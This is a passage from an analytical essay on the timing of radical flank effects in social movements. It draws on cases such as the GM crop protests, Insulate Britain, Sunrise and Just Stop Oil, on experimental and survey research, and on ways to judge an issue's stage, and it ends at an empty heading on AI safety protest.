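European protests against genetically modified (GM) crops are probably the best case for acting after an event. Activists, including the German Greens, had questioned the technology since the 1980s, when most people had never heard of it. In March 1996 the British government admitted that BSE, or mad cow disease, had probably spread to people. GM crops arrived in Europe the same year, and in February 1997 Scottish scientists announced they had cloned Dolly the sheep.

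Neither BSE nor Dolly involved GM crops, but officials had spent years assuring people that British beef was safe, so similar assurances about a new kind of food were hard to believe. Newspaper coverage of GM crops increased and became more hostile. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition rose from 46 to 65 percent in France, from 51 to 81 percent in Greece and from 33 to 51 percent in Britain.

Activists expanded their tactics in the same years. Some destroyed test fields or blocked ships carrying GM crops, while Friends of the Earth pressed supermarkets to stop selling GM food. From 1997 several governments banned crops that the European Union had approved. The British supermarket chain Iceland dropped GM ingredients in March 1998, and other large chains had followed by the spring of 1999. That June, five countries refused to approve any new GM crops, which began an unofficial moratorium that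 lasted for years.

All three of Kingdon's streams are clear in this case. The food scares were the problem, and a ban was a simple solution that national governments could impose without waiting for the rest of Europe. Green parties were in office in several countries and wanted to use that power. Public attention to the campaign was still at an early stage in 1996, but the environmental organizations behind it were old and well known.

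It is less clear that a radical flank helped the moderates. Crop destroyers stayed on good terms with mainstream groups, and Greenpeace used both lobbying and direct action, so the public saw no sharp contrast between radicals and moderates. Much of the destruction was also secret and aimed at making trials too expensive. European field trials fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002, but companies also had less reason to test crops they could not sell. The food scares might have produced much of the opposition without any sabotage. The campaign's success is also not evidence that it was right, since most scientists consider approved GM crops safe to eat.

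### Insulate Britain before COP26

Insulate Britain timed its protests around a scheduled event, the COP26 climate conference in Glasgow. On September 13, 2021, seven weeks before world leaders met there, its members began sitting down on the M25, the motorway around London. They wanted the government to pay for insulating all social housing by 2025 and to produce a binding plan for all other homes by 2030.

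The conference made Britain's climate record newsworthy and gave ministers a reason to avoid embarrassment. But the government, not the delegates in Glasgow, decided whether to insulate British houses. Its key decisions were the heating strategy, published on October 19, and the budget eight days later. The most prominent new offer in the strategy was a £5,000 grant toward heat pumps, and the strategy fell far short of what the group wanted.

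The blockades probably made home insulation more prominent, since British newspapers began using the word "insulation" much more often. They also made the group very unpopular, with about seven in ten people opposing its actions in a YouGov poll that October. Established charities had campaigned for warmer homes for years, so the government had moderates to turn to, but it didn't offer them a better program in return for calm.

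The protests may instead have opened a policy window for the government. Ministers already had a policing bill before Parliament, and in November they added new offenses aimed at this kind of protest. The House of Lords removed them in January 2022, but Parliament passed similar ones in 2023. In Kingdon's terms, the protesters had supplied a problem, traffic disruption, to ministers who had a solution ready.

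Insulate Britain said in February 2022 that it had failed. Two months later the regulator's cap on household energy bills rose by 54 percent, and that November the government announced £1 billion for insulation. If the campaign had started a year later, it could have made the same demand when millions of people were worried about heating their homes. Its organizers could hardly have foreseen this when they began in September 2021. Gas prices were already rising, but Russia had not yet invaded Ukraine.

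### The Sunrise Movement's sit-in

The Sunrise Movement, an American youth climate group founded in 2017, used a window in the politics stream. Democrats won control of the House of Representatives on November 6, 2018. A week later, about 200 young people occupied the office of Nancy Pelosi, the House Democratic leader, and police arrested 51 of them. The protesters wanted a special committee to write a Green New Deal, a plan to cut emissions rapidly while creating jobs. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, who had just won her seat, joined them, which made the sit-in national news.

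The timing was good. Pelosi needed her party's votes to become Speaker, and in January the House would adopt its rules for the next two years. The protesters asked for something Pelosi could grant under those rules without the Senate or the president. A sympathizer was also about to enter the House, and the protesters had a draft text for her to circulate.

In January the House created a Select Committee on the Climate Crisis, without subpoena power or a mandate to write a Green New Deal. Pelosi had already said she wanted to revive an earlier climate committee, so the sit-in may have contributed little to the creation of this one. The sit-in had a much clearer effect on attention. Few Americans had heard of a Green New Deal before November, and by the following spring most Democratic presidential candidates supported one.

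The policy stream was much less ready. The resolution that Ocasio-Cortez and Senator Ed Markey introduced in February 2019 set broad goals and left the legislation for later. Republicans attacked it before its supporters had agreed on what it would involve, and support among Republican voters fell. In March the Senate voted 57 to 0 against taking it up, with most Democrats voting "present".

The committee that Sunrise thought too weak then did some of the missing work, publishing a plan of more than 500 pages in June 2020, months before Democrats won the presidency and the Senate. In 2022, Democrats passed the Inflation Reduction Act, then the country's largest climate law. Many groups had been drafting proposals, so it would be a stretch to credit the law to a sit-in four years earlier. But the sequence suggests that radicals may help during one window by getting moderates to prepare for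 the next.

### Hydroelectric licenses

Individual cases can easily be interpreted in several ways, so a study of hundreds of comparable decisions is useful. In *The Radical Flank Revisited*, Grandy and Hiatt followed 778 applications for American hydroelectric licenses between 1987 and 2019. Activists opposed some with protests, which Grandy and Hiatt count as radical, and some with formal objections, which they count as moderate. About 12 percent of applications faced both. Most projects eventually got a license, so the study mainly measured delay.

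States can add their own conditions to these federal licenses, but some give their regulators more discretion than others. Grandy and Hiatt measured this discretion with an index of laws that protect private property against regulation, with more laws meaning less discretion.

Where discretion was high, the combination of protests and objections lengthened licensing by 90 percent, or 1,526 days, on an average wait of 1,695. Where discretion was low, the same combination shortened licensing by 33 percent, or 560 days. Across all applications, the combination had no statistically clear effect, so researchers who ignored discretion might have concluded that radical flanks didn't matter.

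Grandy and Hiatt attribute this to who takes the blame. Regulators with discretion are held responsible for their decisions, so protests threaten their reputation and give them reason to satisfy the moderates. Regulators with little discretion can blame the legislators who wrote the rules, and those legislators can dismiss the whole movement as extreme. The study suggests that if a captured or negligent agency let a disaster happen, elected officials might step in to discipline it, and a negative flank effect could become positive.

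These results are a problem for any simple theory of stages, because the same national movement, in the same decades, got opposite outcomes depending on who was deciding. But supporters of the late view can also cite them, since a regulator with no freedom to compromise isn't ready to bargain. The low-discretion result rests on few cases, about 22 if 12 percent of the group's 187 applications faced both tactics. The study also counted any protest on the same river in the previous three years, so it can't show whether protests work better close to a decision.

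### Naming the window afterwards

The fourth view can easily become impossible to disprove, because its supporters can infer whether the window was open from whether a law followed radical action. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis report that critics have faulted studies in Kingdon's tradition for failing to define and measure the main concepts consistently.

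The cases people remember are also a biased sample. Suppose radicals act soon after 20 of 40 chemical accidents, and new laws follow six of those 20 accidents and five of the other 20. A historian who studied only the eleven laws would find six apparent successes for the radicals. But laws would have followed 30 percent of the accidents with radical action and 25 percent of those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

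Many events lead to no reform. *During Disaster* gives the example of school shootings, which get a great deal of attention but seldom change policy. On such bitterly disputed issues, each side floods the debate with its own account of the problem to keep the other side's off the agenda. The article also cites research that single events tend not to open policy windows, which are more likely to open as experience of a problem accumulates. If so, the third accident in a series may matter more than the first, and the stage of the issue becomes important again. Birkland's encyclopedia article *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process* also notes that focusing events work differently at different times.

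Some dangers may never produce a focusing event. *During Disaster* argues that even COVID-19 did not fit the classic definition of one, because it spread over months, was not confined to one place and did not surprise experts. A movement against a slowly growing harm could wait a long time for an event like the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill.

Radicals can also spoil an event that would otherwise have helped the moderates. In the week after the solvent explosion, reporters would ask why the tank failed and who had inspected it. If protesters then blocked the road to the hospital, the company could talk about blocked ambulances instead. The suffragettes' arson similarly drew attention away from the arguments for women's votes. The risk is probably greatest just after an event, when the moderates already have the public's attention and little to gain from a second story.

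Earlier radical action might be more useful in that situation. Officials often escape blame by saying that nobody could have foreseen a disaster, but that excuse is harder to make if people went to prison the year before for warning about it. This would be a reason to act long before any policy window opens, although the benefit would depend on a disaster that might never happen.

To test this view fairly, researchers would have to choose the events first, using measures such as deaths or damage, and only then look for radical action and reforms. They would also need data on how the public saw the moderates before each event. Researchers could survey people before and after a Just Stop Oil protest in 2022 because they knew when it was coming. Accidents come without warning, so a similar comparison would require surveys that were already asking the same questions every month.

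## What studies of radical flanks show about timing

The four views disagree on three points that research could in principle settle.

- Must moderates exist first, as the late view holds, or can they benefit from radicals who acted years before them?
- Is attention or agreement scarcer? Disruption tends to gain the first and lose the second, so its value depends on which one the cause lacks.
- Does the stage cause the effect or merely accompany it? The early and late views treat the stage as a cause. But radicals might matter only when a policy window is open, or the exhaustion that ends a protest cycle might also produce the radicals. The stage would then be a sign of something else.

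### Before, during and after a wave of protest

*Waves of Contention*, by Robnett, Glasser and Trammell, compares stages most directly. It examines the American civil rights, animal rights and AIDS movements before, during and after a wave of protest, and divides their organizations into conservative, moderate and radical ones. The conservative groups make it easier to reach state officials, and the moderate groups connect the conservative groups with the radical ones. By Haines's standard of legitimacy, both the conservative and the moderate groups would probably count as moderates.

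They find that a radical flank has no positive effect before the wave or at its peak when the state is repressing the movement heavily. Strong ties between the radicals and the other groups don't help either. After the peak, or once the authorities have made concessions, the other groups benefit from distancing themselves from the radicals if there is no repression.

One finding concerns an earlier stage with repression and the other a later stage without it, so either the stage or the repression could explain the difference. Separating the two would require comparing movements that escaped repression before the peak with movements that suffered it afterward, and three movements are too few for that. The study also finds that radicals without formal organization seem to provoke repression, so they may help create the conditions in which they don't help other groups.

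The benefit of distancing also has two possible explanations. Gupta's argument would predict it, since moderates in her model win concessions by standing apart from radicals who alarm the authorities. But the radicals might instead have become an embarrassment, in which case the moderates would have done even better if the radicals had stopped their activism.

The finding about the earlier stages seems to conflict with Haines's funding data, in which moderates' income rose while Southern police were beating demonstrators. Donors in New York had little to fear from those police, so repression may have limited political gains without stopping donations.

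*Waves of Contention* also suggests that moderates' access depends on more than their age and size. Moderate organizations became fully incorporated only where there were no conservative organizations, and elsewhere they became only slightly institutionalized.

### Campaigns against governments

Statistical studies of whole campaigns cover many more cases but provide less evidence about stages. Chenoweth and Schock analyzed 106 mass nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that aimed to remove a government, end an occupation or secede. Of the 48 that took place alongside an armed struggle, 22 (46 percent) succeeded, compared with 35 (60 percent) of the other 58. A gap that large would arise by chance about one time in seven, and it remained statistically insignificant when they controlled for factors such as population and democracy.

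Armed groups that grew out of the movement seemed to do more harm, since only 12 of 29 campaigns with such groups succeeded. That difference was also no longer statistically significant with the controls.

Armed flanks were more clearly associated with lower participation. In countries with the same population, campaigns with an armed flank drew about 50,000 people at their peak, compared with about 100,000 for the others. Larger campaigns succeeded more often, so armed groups might reduce a campaign's chance of success by discouraging people from joining. But Chenoweth and Schock point out that small campaigns may turn to violence to make up for their size, in which case low participation would have led to the armed flank.

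Chenoweth and Schock's data are a poor test of the early view because they count a campaign as successful only if it achieved all its aims within a year of its peak. If radicals made a reform possible ten years later, the campaign would still count as a failure. The data set also covers only major campaigns, so it leaves out causes that never became well known. Chenoweth and Schock found that the effect of armed flanks didn't change from one decade to another, but campaigns in the same decade could be at different stages.

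*A Quantitative Reevaluation of Radical Flank Effects within Nonviolent Campaigns* (Tompkins 2015) used a later version of the same data set, which follows campaigns year by year. A radical flank made repression more likely and more severe. It was most strongly linked to lower mobilization after the repression, but it didn't necessarily harm the campaign's overall progress. Plausibly, radicals provoke the state into repression, which then frightens people away. Since *Waves of Contention* also found no benefit from radical flanks under heavy repression, repression may explain more about when they help than the movement's stage does.

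Newer work has mostly refined the distinction between kinds of violence. In *The Role of Violence in Nonviolent Resistance*, Chenoweth (2023) reviewed the evidence and concluded that organized armed violence appears to reduce a nonviolent movement's chances of success, while the effects of unarmed collective violence are more ambiguous. This research provides little evidence about radicals who block roads and reject violence.

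Gamson's 53 American protest groups, active between 1800 and 1945, are a better match for ordinary reform movements. Chenoweth and Schock report that the less militant groups were no more likely to succeed when more militant groups shared their general interests. When Jack Goldstone reanalyzed the data, he found signs that political conditions mattered more than the groups' own characteristics. Grandy and Hiatt found that regulators' discretion could reverse a flank effect. Both findings support the suspicion that a movement's stage is often a proxy for the decision-makers' circumstances.

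### Whether moderates must come first

In three of Chenoweth and Schock's four case studies, the armed struggle began before the mass nonviolent campaign, which provides some evidence about timing.

| Nonviolent campaign | When the armed struggle began | Third parties turned to the nonviolent side as an alternative | Estimated effect on its chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philippines, 1983–86 | 14 years earlier | Yes | None overall |
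| Burma, 1988 | Decades earlier | No | Weakly negative |
| South Africa, 1952–61 | During the campaign | No | Strongly negative |
| South Africa, 1983–94 | About 20 years earlier | Yes | Weakly positive |

Communist guerrillas in the Philippines began fighting in 1969, but the mass nonviolent movement against President Ferdinand Marcos formed only in 1983, after the murder of the opposition leader Benigno Aquino. Wealthy Filipinos and some American officials feared a communist revolution, which probably made the new democratic opposition more attractive to them. So radicals can precede moderates by many years and still make them look acceptable. However, the guerrillas were still fighting in 1983, so the case doesn't show that this effect can continue after the radicals are gone.

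Events in Burma followed the same order but didn't bring the same benefit. Thailand, Japan and China had the closest ties to the military government and would not abandon it, so no influential outsider was looking for a moderate alternative. The government also used the old insurgencies to justify shooting unarmed protesters.

The worst result came in South Africa in the 1950s, when violence broke out in the middle of a nonviolent campaign. Riots in October 1952 gave the government a reason for new laws against civil disobedience, although the campaign's organizers condemned the violence. Chenoweth and Schock think the later South African campaign kept its foreign support largely because the African National Congress mostly attacked installations and spared white civilians. That campaign differed from the earlier one in other ways too, so the contrast is weak evidence that outsiders cope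 better with a radical flank they already know. Chenoweth and Schock also deliberately chose two successes and two failures and estimated the effects by weighing which mechanisms were present, so the four cases can't establish a rule.

Experiments can isolate the contrast better. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two, with 2,772 participants in total. In one, people read about an animal rights group that either held peaceful demonstrations or blocked traffic and threw blood and entrails over meat trucks. The group wanted either more humane farms or a complete end to eating animals. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group. The other experiment did the same for the climate movement.

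When the other group had used radical tactics, people saw the moderate group as less radical, identified with it more and supported it more. In the climate experiment, average support rose from 69.3 to 73.2 points, and willingness to sign the moderates' petition or attend their event rose by a similar amount. The increase in support was small in both experiments, about 0.14 standard deviations. The other group's demands made almost no difference to this support, so the experiments are little help in judging someone like Garrison, who was radical mainly in his demands.

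The radicals came first in these experiments, as the early view assumes, but only by a few minutes. Simpson and colleagues warn that this short gap probably favors a contrast between the two groups. After a longer gap, people may have absorbed the radicals into their general impression of the movement, and may judge a moderate group by that impression when they meet it. If so, radicals who act many years before moderates exist could reverse the effect the experiments found.

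Dasch and colleagues put both groups in the same newspaper article, so participants read about both at once. In the British experiment, support for the moderates averaged 4.12 on a seven-point scale when the other group was violent and 3.36 when it was peaceful. In the American experiment the figures were 3.83 and 3.56, a difference that could be due to chance. The main effect there was on support for the radicals, which averaged 2.70 when both groups were violent and 1.91 when the other group was peaceful, so a moderate group can evidently make a radical one look worse.

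Dasch and colleagues included readers who saw only violent groups, but those readers had no moderate group to judge. Both teams' results support the late view's claim that a contrast with radicals works when moderates are present. Neither team introduced a moderate group long after the radicals, so the results don't show whether radicals help moderates who appear a year later.

### Whether attention or agreement is scarcer

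The loss of sympathy is fairly well established. In six experiments described in Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Activist's Dilemma*, Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found that extreme protest made people identify less with movements including animal rights and opposition to abortion. Feinberg and Willer also worked on the 2022 experiments, which found a gain for the moderates beside the radicals.

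The best evidence from a real protest comes from Just Stop Oil's blockade of the M25 motorway from November 7 to 11, 2022. Social Change Lab knew the dates in advance and commissioned a representative survey of 1,741 British adults just before the blockade, 1,415 of whom answered again afterward. The share who supported Friends of the Earth, a long-established and more moderate group, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 percent. People whose awareness of Just Stop Oil increased more tended to warm more to Friends of the Earth. Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues later published the study as *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (2024).

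The survey had no comparison group that missed the protest. The UN climate conference COP27 was also under way, and people who followed the news closely that fortnight might have learned more about both organizations. Social Change Lab replies that awareness of Just Stop Oil was associated with support for Friends of the Earth but not with support for climate policies. General interest in the climate should have raised both kinds of support. This reply is reasonable, although asking about the two groups back to back may have sharpened the contrast. Brent Simpson worked on both the survey and the earlier experiments, so they aren't fully independent.

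Support for climate policies rose between the two surveys, but it did not rise more among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil. It may have risen less among them, though the difference was not statistically clear. There was also weak evidence of polarization, in that awareness of Just Stop Oil was associated with lower support for climate policies among people who had never identified with Friends of the Earth. The radicals seem to have helped Friends of the Earth as an organization without advancing its goals.

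Before the blockade, 87 percent of respondents already said they had heard of Just Stop Oil, and 92 percent said so afterward. In April, when the group was blocking oil depots, the figure was just over 60 percent. Social Change Lab found no sign in April that the protests had reduced support for climate policies. It suspects that the results differed from those of the later blockade because the April protests involved more people and caused the public less trouble, but disruption might also reduce support less while a group is still fairly new.

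*Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, a preprint on a large French experiment, found greater harm and no benefit. A representative sample of 8,001 people read about a peaceful march, an office occupation, a blockade of public transport or damage to infrastructure, or were in a control group. The more extreme the action, the more it reduced support for the activists, willingness to join the climate movement and support for climate policies. A more moderate group gained nothing. If the sample was split evenly, each group had about 1,600 people, enough to detect an effect as large as the one Simpson and colleagues found. The French result therefore seriously challenges theirs, and suggests that any benefit from the contrast with radicals depends on the country or on how researchers present the groups.

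Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes more recent work by Nylund and colleagues, whose findings fall between these results. They described either a peaceful rally or a blockade with spray paint to 178 Australian psychology students and 511 British adults. Reading about the blockade could alienate people from the activists, but the researchers found no evidence that it reduced support for the wider movement or for climate action. With samples this small, they could have missed a modest drop in support.

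Moderates may also need people to agree with the cause before a contrast with radicals can help them. In Dasch and colleagues' American experiment, moderates gained support only among readers who already had strong environmental sympathies. Nearly all the British readers had such sympathies, which may be why the gain was clearer among them. The statistical test for a difference between sympathizers and others was inconclusive, so this evidence is only suggestive. If the pattern holds up, the contrast would win moderates few supporters while a cause is obscure, unless many people would sympathize as soon as they heard of it.

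These experiments can't show whether the attention a protest gains is worth the sympathy it loses, because every participant reads about the protest, even when no newspaper would have covered it. Wouters and Lefevere's study of Belgian television measured attention but not viewers' opinions of the protesters. Someone deciding whether to block a road for an unknown cause needs both measurements for the same protest.

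The content of the coverage matters too. Climate Matters' *How (radical) protest affects publics* argues that when the public considers a protest legitimate, discussion is more likely to focus on the issue than on the conflict. It suggests that radicals and moderates should stress similar grievances so that moderates can use the attention radicals generate. For a cause with no moderates, the wording of the news may matter more than any contrast between factions. *Do Words Matter* (Testori, 2026) treats the framing of radical climate action separately from how people compare factions.

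### Why the stage hardly varies

Most of these studies therefore examine radical flanks at a late stage of attention, organization or both.

| Study | How familiar the subject was | When people could first notice moderates |
|---|---|---|
| Simpson and colleagues | Animal farming and climate change were well known | Minutes after reading about the radicals |
| Dasch and colleagues | Readers knew of climate change, though the groups were invented | In the same article as the radicals |
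| Ostarek and colleagues | 87 percent had heard of the radical group | Decades before the radicals existed |
| Chenoweth and Schock | The campaigns were major national conflicts | Once a mass nonviolent campaign was under way |

Researchers have practical reasons to study movements that are already well known. Social Change Lab chose Just Stop Oil partly because a survey can detect an effect on the whole population only if most people notice the protest. If 2 percent of its 1,415 respondents had heard of a blockade against the dry-cleaning solvent, only about 28 people could have reacted to it. Historians need records, and movements that end without becoming well known leave few.

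Experimenters could more easily study unfamiliar issues, since they can invent an issue just as they can invent a protest group. But they have mainly wanted to know whether a flank effect exists at all, and it makes sense to test that with a familiar issue and a clearly described moderate group.

### A study that would vary it

An experiment on the solvent could vary the stage of attention. For six weeks, researchers would send half the participants short news items about the solvent and the other half items about something else. Everyone would then read about a protest by the same group. Within each half, some participants would read about a blockade and an equal number about a peaceful rally. Finally, everyone would read about the medical charity and say whether they supported it. The early view predicts that the blockade would help the charity more among people who had never heard of the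 solvent.

The researchers would be looking for a difference between two effects, which takes a large sample. Suppose the blockade raised support for the charity by 0.14 standard deviations among people who knew the issue and by nothing among the others. For an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 percent threshold, each of the four groups would need

n = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.14² = 1,600

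people, or 6,400 in all. If a fifth dropped out along the way, as in the Just Stop Oil survey, the researchers would have to recruit about 8,000, roughly the size of the French sample. If the blockade's effect merely halved, they would need four times as many.

A second experiment could vary the organizational stage by changing when people hear of the charity. Some would read about it a week before the blockade, some on the same day and some three months later. For each timing, a comparison group would read about a peaceful rally instead of the blockade. This would test Simpson and colleagues' warning about long gaps. If the blockade raised support among people who heard of the charity the same day but lowered it among those who heard three months later, radicals who act before moderates exist probably make the moderates' work harder.

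Neither experiment could vary the bargaining stage, because survey participants have nothing to concede. Testing its effect would require real targets. For example, protesters and the charity could agree on a list of 200 dry-cleaning chains and toss a coin for each to decide whether the protesters went there before the charity made contact or after talks had begun. Researchers would then record what each chain agreed to. The chains would hear about one another, which would make the two groups harder to compare, and the protesters would have to give up control over when they acted.

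Researchers could make a less exact comparison using existing campaigns. Chenoweth and Schock recommend collecting data on individual events, including the timing of violence, which would show whether violence came before or after participation fell. If researchers also recorded when the first moderate organization appeared and when the authorities made their first offer, they could compare radical action before and after each. They would still have to explain why the radicals acted when they did.

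## How to tell what stage an issue has reached

Advice about timing is useful only to campaigners who can tell what stage an issue has reached at the time. Historians can identify when concern about an issue peaked because they know what happened afterward, but a campaigner who sees concern falling can't be sure whether it is the start of a long decline or a pause before a higher peak.

### Testing Downs against government records

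Downs relied on his own impressions of public attention, so Peters and Hogwood looked for something they could count. They used the official manual of the US government to record every change in the structure of federal organizations between March 1933 and July 1982, and found 2,071. These changes included founding a new body, abolishing an old one, and replacing one body with another. They chose organizations partly because setting one up takes an explicit decision, whereas a budget can grow just because more people qualify for a benefit. The measure is imperfect because governments sometimes rearrange offices without changing any policy.

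Organizational activity had a clear peak decade in almost every policy area. Peters and Hogwood compared these peaks with 79 Gallup polls that asked Americans to name the most important problem facing the country. Of the twelve policy areas that came up in the polls, organizational activity peaked in the same decade as public concern in seven, in the following decade in four, and in the decade before in only one, social welfare. A burst of reorganization in Washington was therefore a fairly good sign that public concern was at its peak or just past it. The founding of new bodies was a weaker sign, because it peaked before public concern in three areas.

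Decades are too coarse a measure for planning a protest. A match within the same decade could mean that the government acted several years before or after public concern peaked. Peters and Hogwood call these results tentative partly for that reason.

Their figures for energy also show that a decline can be misleading. Of all the changes to federal energy organizations, 16 percent took place in the 1940s, 11 percent in the 1950s and 4 percent in the 1960s. Anyone who saw that decline in 1969 would probably have concluded that the issue was finished. But the energy crisis came in the 1970s, and 54 percent of the changes took place between 1970 and 1982.

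### Competition and repeated cycles

The sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk made a more basic objection to fixed stages in *The rise and fall of social problems* (1988). In their model, problems compete for scarce public attention in several "arenas", such as the news media and political institutions. Each arena has a limited carrying capacity, so one problem usually gains attention at another's expense. A few problems reach what they called celebrity status. According to a summary quoted in Hudson's *Celebrity status*, professionals and activists keep a larger number alive with some public attention, and most stay at the margins.

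On this account, the dry-cleaning solvent could disappear from the news because a war had started, even though nothing about the solvent had changed and nobody was bored with it, and it could return when the war ended. Downs knew that new issues displace old ones, but he treated this as part of a sequence that almost always runs in the same order. If Hilgartner and Bosk are right, an issue's history is much less useful for predicting what will happen to it next.

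Nisbet and Huge (2006), in *Attention Cycles and Frames in the Plant Biotechnology Debate*, found that news coverage of genetically modified crops rose twice. They collected 767 articles published in *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* between 1978 and 2004. Coverage rose to 31 articles in 1987, then fell below twenty a year for most of the 1990s. It peaked in 2000, when environmental groups found taco shells containing corn approved only for animals.

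Plant biotechnology got modest coverage even at its peak. A search of the two newspapers for 2000 found 155 articles on it and 774 on Elián González, a Cuban boy at the center of a custody dispute. Judged only by its own history, the biotechnology debate had reached its peak of attention, but someone who compared it with other issues could reasonably have said that most people had barely noticed it.

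Concern about the environment as a whole has also risen and fallen more than once. Kenneth Hornback, in a thesis on the American environmental movement, found that the public following it closely grew from 1968 to 1970 and shrank from 1970 to 1972. But when Dunlap and Scarce (1991) reviewed national polls in *Environmental problems and protection*, they found that support for environmental protection had recently risen substantially. By 1995 journalists were again writing about the movement's death. The environmental scientist Donella Meadows (1995) complained about this "frenetic periodicity" in the news and thought that the public's interest had never waned.

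### Polls and news counts

The usual measure of attention is an open-ended poll question. The polling company Ipsos asks British adults to name the most important issue facing the country, and then any other important issues. Because respondents name the issues themselves, their answers measure salience better than a question about whether climate change is serious, to which most people will say yes.

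The answers can change quickly. Ipsos' *Public concern about climate change and pollution doubles to a near-record level* (2021) reported that 32 percent of people named the environment in August 2021, up 16 points in a month. Ipsos conducted the interviews around the release of a major United Nations report on climate science. By October the figure had dropped to 24 percent, and a campaigner might well have decided that the peak had passed. In November, Ipsos (2021) recorded 40 percent, the highest since it first included the issue in 1988. Those interviews covered the end of the COP26 conference in Glasgow.

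The wording of a poll question also affects how much people seem to care about an issue. In Ipsos MORI's *Issues Index November 2021* (2021), the 40 percent is the share who named the environment in answer to either question, and only 21 percent called it the most important issue.

These polls are almost useless for obscure issues. Ipsos interviewed 1,009 people that November. If one adult in 500 would name the solvent, a sample of that size would include about two of them. If that share doubled, the poll would find only about two more, a change that could easily be due to chance.

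News counts can detect smaller changes, but most of the articles counted may be about arrests. Coverage can also be lowest when the important decisions are being made. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration settled its rules for genetically modified food in 1992 and approved the first genetically modified tomato in 1994, but the two newspapers published little on the subject in those years. Nisbet and Huge argue that the lack of coverage helped scientists and industry keep other groups out of the decisions. Activists who waited for the headlines of 2000 would have missed both decisions.

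### Groups, staff and budgets

To judge the organizational stage, a campaigner can look at the number of moderate groups, how fast new ones are forming, and their staff and funding. These change slowly, so last year's figures are usually still a fair guide. They can stay high even when attention is low. Clifford and Lowe (1980) wrote in *The Countryside in 1980* that British alarm about the environment had diminished since the early 1970s, but support for the environmental movement remained strong.

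Organizations may also help sustain attention. The University of Kansas's *Political interest in environmental issues persisted despite economic recession* (2015) reports the political scientist Robert Rohrschneider's view that an "infrastructure" of green parties and interest groups keeps environmental issues alive when public attitudes change. If so, a fall in the polls is less likely to last when moderates are well established.

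Totals can still mislead. A large conservation charity may have hundreds of staff but only one who works on the solvent. Directories tend to omit groups that have closed, which makes past efforts look smaller than they were. A count of new groups can include the radical flank itself, as a count of American antislavery societies in the 1830s would. If donors give in response to headlines, a sudden rise in income may reflect attention more than the durability of the organizations.

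### Bills, hearings and talks

Bills, hearings and meetings with officials are the visible signs of bargaining, but all of them can happen without real willingness to settle. British suffragists had a majority of 71 for a bill in 1897 and still waited 21 years for a law. Legislators can hold a hearing to look busy, and a minister can invite a charity to talks to delay a decision.

Signs that require a commitment from the decision-maker, such as parliamentary time, money in a budget, or a draft with dates in it, are more reliable. Checking where the decision will be made also helps, because a campaigner who watches only the legislature could miss a settlement inside a regulatory agency.

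Radicals are usually badly placed to tell when an issue has reached this stage. The people who know most about private talks are the officials and moderates in them, and both have reasons to exaggerate how close they are to a deal. A minister may want the blockades to stop, and a charity may want to protect its access. Radicals who have heard "we're nearly there" for ten years will understandably discount it, even when it is true.

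### British climate protest, 2018 to 2025

British climate protest is a useful example because its radical groups are recent and their dates are clear. Extinction Rebellion began in 2018, and Insulate Britain blocked roads in the autumn of 2021. Just Stop Oil emerged in February 2022, and in March 2025 it announced the end of its street action. The Week's *Why Just Stop Oil finally stopped* describes it as a youth-led offshoot of Extinction Rebellion and other groups.

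| Moment | Attention | Moderate organizations | Bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, Extinction Rebellion begins | Long familiar, with earlier peaks | Late | Late on the national emissions target |
| Autumn 2021, Insulate Britain blocks roads | At a record by November | Late | Early on its insulation demands |
| February 2022, Just Stop Oil begins | Just after the record, direction unknown | Late | Early on new oil and gas licenses |
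| March 2025, Just Stop Oil announces its end | Uncertain | Late | Late on new licenses, early on ending oil and gas use |

Extinction Rebellion was new in 2018, but it took up an old issue. The Independent reports that the environment topped the Ipsos list in July 1989, at 35 percent, and tied for first place a year later, at 30 percent. Friends of the Earth and Greenpeace had been campaigning in Britain for decades. Parliament had passed a Climate Change Act in 2008, and in October 2018, shortly before Extinction Rebellion's first large protests, ministers asked their official advisers about a tougher target. Parliament adopted that target, net zero emissions by 2050, in June 2019. Because ministers made their request before the protests, the protesters probably don't deserve all the credit, although their blockades in April 2019 may have made the target easier to pass.

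The bargaining stage depended on the demand. Ministers who were willing to set a distant target would not pay to insulate every home, which Insulate Britain wanted, or stop licensing new oil and gas fields, which Just Stop Oil wanted. Both Conservative and Labour governments called Just Stop Oil's members "zealots", according to *Just Stop Oil calls it quits* (Mathiesen, 2025).

Someone who thinks radical flanks help most early would have advised against starting Just Stop Oil in February 2022, because the public had already known about the problem for thirty years. Someone who thinks they help most late would have said to wait, because the moderates were ready but nobody in power would bargain over licenses. A believer in policy windows might have been more hopeful, since a general election was due within two and a half years and a new government might have a different policy.

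Labour won the July 2024 election after promising to issue no new oil and gas licenses, and the government confirmed the commitment in early March 2025 (CNN, 2025). On March 27, Just Stop Oil announced that it would stop, saying that its first demand was now government policy (The Canary, *Just Stop Oil*, 2025). HASTA's *Just Stop Oil Call It Quits on Chaos* reports that a government spokesman said the same day that oil and gas had "a future for decades to come in our energy mix". The demand about licenses had reached a late stage, but the group's wider aim of stopping oil had not.

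Public attention by then is harder to judge. King's College London's *Majority of Britons now say climate change among biggest problems country faces* reports a later poll whose result looks impressive, but the poll isn't part of the Ipsos series, so it can't show whether attention had fallen since November 2021. War in Ukraine and higher energy bills had probably drawn some attention away from climate change, as Hilgartner and Bosk would expect.

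The end of street action is not a reliable sign of stage either. Activists may stop because they have won, but Just Stop Oil's activists also faced much harsher penalties than before. AEJ UK's *Just Stop Oil stops?* (2025) reports that in summer 2024 a judge sentenced Roger Hallam, a co-founder of the group, to five years in prison over the disruption of the M25, and four others to four years each. Those were the longest sentences ever for nonviolent protest in Britain. In March 2025 an appeal court reduced them to between two and a half and four years.

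The court's ruling, the government's confirmation and the group's announcement all came in the same month, so their order doesn't show whether victory or deterrence led to the announcement. Records of how many people were still volunteering to risk arrest in 2023 and 2024 would be better evidence. If the number fell sharply after the sentences but before the government confirmed its policy, prison probably mattered more than the group's public statement suggests.

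## AI safety organizations and protest since 2023

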